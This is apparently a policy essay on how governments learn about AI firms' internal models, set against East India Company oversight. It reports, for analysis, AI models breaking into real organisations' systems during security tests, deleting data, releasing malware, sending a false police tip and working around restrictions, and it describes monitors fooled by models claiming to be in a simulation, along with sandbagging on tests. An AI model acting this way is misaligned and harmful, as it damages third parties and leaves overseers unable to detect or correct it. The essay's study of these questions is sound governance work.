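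The information asymmetry is the most serious of the three problems because it makes the other two hard to detect. A regulator normally establishes its authority over an activity before demanding details. With an internal model, it would need some details first, such as how much computing power went into training, to know whether it had authority. Under the Senate bill, officials could demand a model's code and training data, but only from a firm they already knew to ask. Kwon and Casper think a company could break that law undetected for years unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

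They give several reasons why these problems persist. Using a model to write code is both ordinary business and part of developing the next model, so any rule that separates research from use will restrict some harmless experiments or leave a loophole. Firms also have real trade secrets, and a regulator that collected them could leak them. Competition discourages firms from protecting a valuable internal model against theft, because the precautions are expensive and slow down its use. A firm could therefore leave a model exposed to foreign spies while keeping it secret from its own government.

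One remedy they discuss is to base a firm's duties on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would target the right models but depend on firms' own descriptions of what their models do. A limit on the total computing power a model uses would be easier to check, though it might miss some dangerous models and catch harmless ones.

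All of this comes from reading legal texts, so it shows what a firm could lawfully withhold, or conceal with little risk of detection, but not how much firms have concealed.

### What firms must report, and when

The table sets out the main reporting duties, as Kwon and Casper describe them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission |
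| Incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
| Regular reports on internal use | A confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | A confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | A high-level description of the firm's safety procedures |
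| Detailed report on a new model | Before release to third parties | Before release to third parties | When the model goes on the market |
| Registration of developers | None | Before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, renewed every two years | None |

So the rules cover internal models, but firms have to reveal much less about them. The quarterly summaries need not include the test results behind them, and neither state has an independent way to check them. Officials can learn from New York's register which firms to watch, but not which models those firms are running. European regulators may learn about a firm's general procedures and any serious accident, but still know little about what its internal models can do.

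The American reports also go to state offices rather than to the federal agencies that deal with national security. Both laws allow the states to pass the reports on to other parts of government.

Some other dangerous industries face stricter rules before they sell anything. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for seven kinds of hazardous product and focused on the three they thought most like AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm could spread: biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, and new pesticides. They found recurring requirements to assess risks in advance, share safety information with selected outsiders, and restrict who inside the organisation may handle the product.

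These precedents counter the objection that a government should not inspect something a company has not yet sold. They are less helpful on how to inspect an internal model, which, unlike a toxin, can gain new abilities between inspections. Stix and colleagues propose that a developer write a report on each advanced model before using it internally, and share the critical parts with relevant government agencies. In return, the government could offer help with energy supplies and security.

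According to an earlier paper, the governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. California and New York changed that within the year, but neither state requires a detailed report before internal use begins.

### The 42 days before Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview shows how long a government might wait to hear about an important internal model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. The first version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026.

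| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version | 0 |
| 26 March | A leak reveals that the model exists | 30 |
| 29 March | The press reports that Anthropic is warning senior US officials | 33 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | 42 |
| 21 April | The civilian cyber defence agency still has no access | 56 |
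| 28 April | The press reports a briefing for congressional staff | 63 |

The leak happened because Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a store of almost 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could search. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reports that two outside security researchers found the files separately. In the draft, Anthropic called the model the most powerful it had built and said the model's hacking abilities were far ahead of any other's. Without the leak, the public would probably have waited the full 42 days to hear of the model from Anthropic.

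Government officials knew before the public did, or at about the same time. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* quotes a statement from Anthropic that it had briefed senior US officials on the model's full capabilities "prior to any external release". Nolan reports that some customers were testing the model by 26 March. If this testing counted as an external release, officials had been briefed by then, at most 30 days after internal use began.

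If Anthropic meant the launch on 7 April, the briefing could have come later. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which drew on government and industry sources, reported on 29 March that the company was privately warning top officials. So at least some officials knew within 33 days, less than half the time that news of the battle of Miani may have taken to reach London. They may have known much sooner, since government organisations were among the model's outside testers. Anthropic doesn't say when those organisations started testing or which countries they served.

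No one has pointed to a law that required Anthropic to brief the Trump administration on its Mythos model. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said "the government has to know about this stuff" and promised to discuss later models too. The whole 42 days could also have fallen between two of the quarterly summaries that California requires.

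Briefing senior officials did not ensure that the rest of the government was informed. Anthropic had also briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a company official said, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a week later that CISA could not use the model, although some other agencies could. Defense One (2026) reported in June that CISA had received full access about a week earlier, but that the White House had still not given it clear instructions on what to do with the model. Anthropic and OpenAI had briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff by late April, in one of the first briefings for lawmakers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

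Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, wrote that the model had caught the administration "flat-footed". He partly blamed the government, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, which made it hard for the company to give officials a clear picture of what was coming. The briefings suggest that the company still gave them some warning, but officials had not prepared for a model like this and took weeks to get it to the agency responsible for defending against such attacks.

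### Weaknesses in encryption

Later in 2026, researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI discovered flaws in some of the mathematics behind encryption while testing unreleased models. Governments badly wanted to know about such flaws, because encryption protects bank transfers, messages and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The two companies reported the flaws in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said the flaws did not immediately threaten the public or affect newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

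VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI firms had been in private talks with the US government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the firms to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

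The public heard about it on 2 December, when the NSA and two other government offices announced that American AI companies "have disclosed discoveries" affecting some encryption in use. The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

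Here the firms and the government kept the secret together. The companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and they had good reason to be cautious, since details could have helped attackers. Even the limited announcements caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes security experts struggling to work out how serious the danger was while the price of Bitcoin plunged.

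The firms said they reported the weaknesses to the government "promptly", but they have not published the dates of their discoveries, so the delay could have been a day or several weeks.

On the public evidence, the government learned of the weaknesses because the firms chose to tell it. The state reporting laws would probably not have helped, because they deal mainly with accidents and summaries of risk, and a model that finds a flaw in someone else's mathematics may be working as its developer intended. On 5 December Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies of the White House accord they had signed in September. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the commitments in it were voluntary.

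The firms may have had less choice than it seems. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the agency might have found the weaknesses itself. The firms had also seen in June how abruptly the government could shut down a model, and had good reason not to be caught hiding something this important.

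Both cases are encouraging signs that the firms are willing to share bad news, especially since the news about encryption led to a request to stop profitable research. But outsiders know only about the discoveries that firms report or fail to hide, so they can't tell how many others there were.

### When the firm writes the report

A firm with an unreleased model is in some ways like an officer on a remote frontier. The firm runs most of the tests, chooses which results to report and writes the summary that officials read, much as Napier chose what to report from Sind. Officials can telephone the firm, but that does not give them an independent account.

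London sometimes had another source, such as Outram's copy of the notes from Sind or Thomas Mitford's account of the preacher at Surat. But such sources reached it mostly by luck, and often months too late.

Governments that oversee AI firms have more sources than those that oversaw chartered companies, and hear from them sooner. Customers had Mythos Preview before it was announced, and two strangers found the draft announcement online. Amazon reported the jailbreak of Fable 5 within two days of its launch. Competitors can also be sources without watching each other. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption separately, so if either had kept quiet, the NSA would still have heard about the problem from the other. A chartered company's officer with the only soldiers for hundreds of miles did not have to worry that a competitor would report what he withheld.

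These sources are less useful the earlier a model is in its life. The leaked draft revealed that Mythos existed and what Anthropic thought of it, but it was the company's own description, and it appeared a month after staff had started using the model. Competitors can reproduce a mathematical discovery, but they can't see what a model is doing on another firm's servers.

Before any customer has access to a model, the firm's staff are the best independent source of information about it. They have to recognise a problem, understand that a regulator would care about it, and risk their careers by reporting it. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers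 who use an internal model every day. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

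## What do AI firms fail to see in their own systems?

A government with access to every file at an AI firm would still not learn about a problem that nobody at the firm had noticed. Such inscrutability, where the firm itself does not know what its system can or will do, differs from secrecy, where the firm knows something the government does not. Developers train their models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so the results often surprise them. In 2026 several AI firms found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, in one case at least six months before the firm noticed.

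### Break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records for anything similar, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which a version of Claude, its AI model, had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs.

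In each test, Anthropic asked the model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. It also told the model that there was no internet access. In fact the model did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers.

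Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 publicly released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, which gave it access to a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped when it identified them as real. The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

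Anthropic's search had missed a fourth incident, from January. It came to light in August, when the company was gathering records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system and read one person's private information. SecurityWeek reports that the model had tried to quit the exercise, but a flaw in the test prevented it, and it continued until it used up its allotted computing power.

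Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, had a similar experience with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access for testing. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July. The institute then found that the AI agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations without permission. It published the news a week later. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

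### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour. For example, Claude obtained data that websites had restricted, and it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. The company said that these cases did minimal harm and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

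One agency was the Philadelphia police. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. The model sent the police a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide detectives. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

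Anthropic described most of the behaviours in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

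### Where the time went

These are the dates for the incidents whose timing is best known:

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the tester noticed | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August | Public: 9 September |
| Earliest of the other three Anthropic break-ins | April | 24 July | Victims: from 27 July; public: 30 July |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | 28 September | Police: 7 October; public: 9 October |
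| Mythos 5 in the UK government's test | By 28 July | 28 July | Public: 4 August |

The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days, and Anthropic itself did not know about it for the first 72. The earliest April break-in went unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days, and Anthropic began contacting the victims three days after finding it. In both cases, most of the delay occurred because Anthropic did not know about the incident. A legal deadline for reporting incidents does little good until someone notices one.

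These delays are about as long as the 78 days that news of the battle of Miani may have taken to reach London in 1843. But London had to wait for a ship, whereas Anthropic already had the records of the April break-in and found it within a day of starting to search. OpenAI's disclosure prompted that search, and the January incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing for an outside investigation. The UK institute found its own incident sooner because its security staff were watching what left its network.

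The dates are also incomplete. Most come from one company that searched its records and published what it found, and the table can't include incidents that nobody has discovered. The longest delays may therefore be missing.

Firms can also overlook faults in their safeguards. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests so that the firm can block them. The company took eleven months to notice the gap, which concerned known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

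### An explanation that did not last

Anthropic found the records, but they did not show why its models had behaved as they did. In July the company said that the three break-ins were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation, and Anthropic accepted those statements as sincere. It was also cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped by itself.

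On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. When its researchers re-ran the newest model from earlier points in its attack, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

The researchers studied Mythos 5 most closely. They showed separate copies of the model the evidence it had seen during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

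The researchers also re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to releasing the malicious software, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it was still about as likely to go ahead. It abandoned its original route when the researchers stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

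Reminders of the rules quickly lost their effect. When the researchers told Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before its next step. If the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It found no single cause in their training, and its tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Some of the new findings are tentative, because the researchers relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results, and their tools for examining a model's internal workings gave only weak evidence about what it had concluded.

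Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. If the company believed its explanation when it wrote the letter, Congress would have received the same mistaken account even under a stricter disclosure law.

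### Low risk on weak evidence

Anthropic had to judge the danger from its models despite these gaps in its knowledge. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, and that their known faults should do little harm. It also argues that severe undiscovered faults are very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if such faults did exist.

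The claim about undiscovered faults is hard to support because Anthropic has to rely on experience with earlier models and on tests that could have missed something. The company acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks, and that their abilities or behaviour could change suddenly as models get larger.

In October, three METR researchers assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After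 seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This makes the low rating less reassuring for later models. If the risk is low because of limited ability, it could rise with each more capable model while Anthropic's methods continue to show nothing wrong. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. They may have missed evidence both for and against the company.

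METR had much more access for two studies it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The other study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tried to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public could not see it, but METR's researchers were uncertain even after seeing it.

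Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at those tests.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that some models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities or appear more cooperative than they are. AISI has found that models often consider the possibility that they are being tested.

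The reverse problem occurred in the break-ins, where Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation and did things it might otherwise have avoided. When Anthropic recreated the incident in an actual simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models always wrote beforehand, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure implies for how they would behave in the real world.

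### Company servants and AI models

These incidents strengthen the comparison between AI systems and company servants, though this is an inference from the cases. When a model exceeds its instructions and its operator finds out from records months later, the model is more like a company servant in Asia than the AI firm is.

The instructions also had gaps. According to ABC News, Anthropic had barred Claude Haiku 4.5 from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but not from filling in and submitting a form. The directors had likewise not foreseen a misbehaving clergyman when they wrote Kerridge's instructions for Surat.

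A model's own account can also mislead its overseers, as Napier's did. Anthropic tested monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or reckless behaviour. These programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

But Napier could decide which papers to forward, and a model usually has no such control over its operator's records. The records of the break-ins included each command and the model's reasoning about it, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. The directors would have learned far more from a complete record of a governor's conversations and orders, even one that arrived six months late.

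Such records are useful only if someone can find and read the relevant parts. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of runs with internet access. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how Greenblatt and colleagues, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They estimated that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. The AI agents they used to help examine about 1,300 very long transcripts repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. The investigators also depended on OpenAI, because they made some of their main discoveries only after the firm gave them fuller data.

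The comparison is weakest on power. A governor-general had lawful authority, an army and supporters at home, and London could not easily reverse what he had done. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began, and the models could not prevent it. Anthropic also had no reason to keep what the models had taken, whereas Peel's cabinet kept Sind partly because giving it up seemed worse than keeping it.

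The ability to switch off a model helps little until someone knows there is a reason to use it. The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work per run, and all had ended before anyone at the company knew about them. Stopping the tests in July could not recover the data that Opus 4.7 had taken in its attack.

The models also differed from company servants in their aims. Napier wanted glory and received a share of the treasure, but Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises it had given them. Napier also withheld facts from his superiors in Sind, whereas in these tests Anthropic unknowingly gave its models false information about the internet.

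Anthropic has since introduced monitors that can block a model's action as it happens, which directors in London could never do to an officer in Asia. In Anthropic's tests, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. If they work as well in everyday use, they could cut the time between a model's action and its discovery from months to seconds. But success on known incidents is weak evidence that the monitors would catch behaviour Anthropic has not thought to look for.

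## Does fast deployment do what slow ships did?

Governments can now learn of events and respond in far fewer days than the East India Company's directors could. But how much a delay matters depends on how fast events move. A director who heard a year late that English cloth was selling badly at Surat could still adjust the next cargo, while in a war a year was far too long. In Sind, Napier won his last major victory 42 days after the amirs signed the treaty. If AI changes quickly enough, a government that takes a few months to respond could be as far behind as the directors were.

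### Measuring delay against events

One way to express this argument is to multiply the oversight gap by the speed of events:

change missed = rate of change × (time to learn + time to decide + time to take effect)

This formula is an illustration, and no one has measured the relationship it describes. Change in AI has no agreed unit, and the formula counts harmless change along with dangerous change. The three times can also overlap, as they did in June 2026, when officials were considering action against Anthropic before they heard about the jailbreak. But the formula does show that a government can fall further behind without slowing down if what it oversees speeds up.

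Major model releases are the easiest unit to count. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* ("A new flagship every six days on average") that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. The table applies these intervals to three delays.

| Case | Length of the gap | Major OpenAI and Anthropic releases in that time |
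|---|---|---|
| A company order with a one-year reply time | 365 days | 5 at the pace of 2023, 20 at the pace of 2026 |
| The June 2026 directive, from launch to withdrawal | About 3.5 days | 0.2 at the pace of 2026 |
| The EU AI Act, from proposal (21 April 2021) to enforcement powers over general-purpose models (2 August 2026) | 1,929 days | About 40 |

The first row shows how many releases a government would miss today if it had to wait a year for a reply. The figure of 40 is approximate because the tally, which reached 44 models by 22 September 2026, includes a few released after 2 August. The tally also starts with ChatGPT in November 2022, so it omits the first 19 months after the proposal.

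By this measure, the emergency order missed almost nothing, and the AI Act missed twice as much as a one-year reply time would today. Another law that took as long would miss more than 100 releases at the 2026 pace.

The June figure is so low partly because it is measured from the launch. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, more than twice the average interval between releases. The earliest of the April break-ins went unnoticed for at least 85 days, nearly five times that interval.

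### How fast AI is changing

Counting releases is an imprecise way to measure the pace of deployment, because some releases change more than others. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, a week later. Riley (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* that GPT-6 Sol was one of two cheaper models OpenAI released in response to a new Anthropic model launched the same day. A lower price matters to customers but gives a safety regulator little new to examine.

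Other releases matter more than they first seem to. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the two main models of November 2025 as incremental improvements, but with them, AI programs that write software went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. An official who had safely ignored several earlier releases could miss a change like that by ignoring one more.

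Pretraining loss measures the models more directly. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before later training teaches it to do things like follow instructions and solve problems. The loss shows how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on some of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

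If change really had become seven times faster, a government with a one-year gap would have to shorten that gap to 51 days to miss no more than before. On the same figures, loss fell at least as much in the six months before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers as in the three years before that.

The factor of seven probably exaggerates how much AI as a whole has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining loss doesn't measure that progress, so it makes the earlier period look slower than it was.

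The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, the pace could drop again once OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it.

METR's time horizons measure what finished models can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In January Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours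 by the end of the year, but by March this already seemed much too low.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons, the length of the longest tasks models can manage, had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, they grow about sevenfold during a one-year gap, but only 2% in the three and a half days of the June case.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It also found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Newer models are already past the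 easy range, so this mainly affects comparisons with older ones.

It is more doubtful whether these gains carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from benchmarks with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. The extrapolation implied that by September 2026 the best models could complete tasks almost 27 hours long with an 80% success rate, while OpenAI's internal estimate was about 12 minutes. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found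 none of them useful.

How far behind a government is therefore depends on what it is worried about. Hacking is close to the tasks on which models improve fastest, because a program can check automatically whether an attack worked. The June directive and the executive order before it both concerned hacking. A government mainly worried about AI replacing researchers or managers probably has more time than the benchmarks suggest.

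Fast releases can also lengthen the time it takes to learn what a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measuring a model typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that METR skips some models because its capacity is limited. After its update of 8 May 2026, the page still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test suite had too few hard tasks. Testers who need two weeks per model and face a release every 18 days have little time to spare, and they also have to write harder tests.

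### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call the tendency of technology to outrun the law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor, described it in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. He argued that the law was falling behind because much of it is written as if technology will stay the same, and because legislatures, agencies and courts were becoming slower to adapt. That slowdown means the gap could widen even if technology advanced at a constant speed.

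Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find the same problem in American law. An agency that wanted to license AI models would first need authority from Congress, and its rulemaking procedures may then be too slow for AI. They add that governments have usually responded to new technology only after a disaster. The United States, for instance, created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

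Acting earlier is also difficult, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was an early British royal commission on cars, which thought their most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

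The AI Act illustrates this Collingridge dilemma. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 listed risky uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants, but had no specific rules for general-purpose models. If the EU had passed it within a year, the law would have been ready before ChatGPT but covered little of the technology behind it. Lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, once they could see the technology they were regulating.

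Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out to be mistakes, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. How closely AI firms resemble officers who seized territory therefore depends partly on how easily a government can undo a release.

### Can a government undo a release?

A firm that releases a model without asking presents its government with something like a fait accompli. The pressures that led ministers to keep unauthorised conquests have rough equivalents. The firm has already paid to train the model, and keeping it on the market costs much less than creating it did. If the model were withdrawn, users and business customers would lose something they rely on. A government may also be reluctant to weaken one of its leading firms while a rival country's firms go on releasing models.

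Users can make it hard for even a model's owner to withdraw it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

In the Fable case, these pressures did not stop the US government, and rivalry with China seems to have been one of its reasons to act. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it yet. One customer's lawsuit suggests there might have been much more resistance after three years.

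Frequent releases may even make a single model easier to give up, since its users would soon have moved to the next one anyway. Taking an ability off the market is harder once several firms offer it. Anthropic found that less capable models could produce the same attack code that had alarmed officials, so withdrawing Fable 5 left that ability available elsewhere.

The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

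The answer depends largely on where the model runs. Fable 5 was a hosted model, meaning it ran on servers Anthropic controlled or could have switched off, and customers reached it over the internet. If a developer instead publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), anyone can download and run a copy without the developer's help.

Italy has dealt with both a model available only through its developer's service and one with published weights. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy almost at once and restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes to protect their privacy. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese firm DeepSeek, ten days after it released its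 R1 model. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy and elsewhere could keep using and modifying their copies of R1 because the firm had published the weights.

An order to withdraw published weights may never take full effect, however quickly a government decides. Governments would have to act before publication, as Mark and Scher propose. They think the US First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, so a restriction on publishing weights could survive in court.

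Knowledge is just as hard to take back. Mark and Scher describe how physicists in 1940 held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The secret was valuable only because nobody had published it. Similarly, withdrawing Fable 5 could not make anyone forget a way around its safeguards or the software flaws that users had already found with it.

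So the comparison with conquest fits published weights better than hosted models. London could in principle have given Sind back, though the soldiers who died there would still have been dead. A company can take a hosted model offline in an evening, but that doesn't undo what people have already done with it.

### Stopping a release, or making the firm wait

In June 2026 the US government acted in a fifth of the average time between model releases. An emergency order can therefore keep up with AI firms if somebody notices the problem and the firm can switch the model off. Such an order is less useful for setting standards. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* dates the end of the controls to 30 June, 18 days after they began. That is about the average time between releases, and the two sides spent much of it working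 out what would count as a repair.

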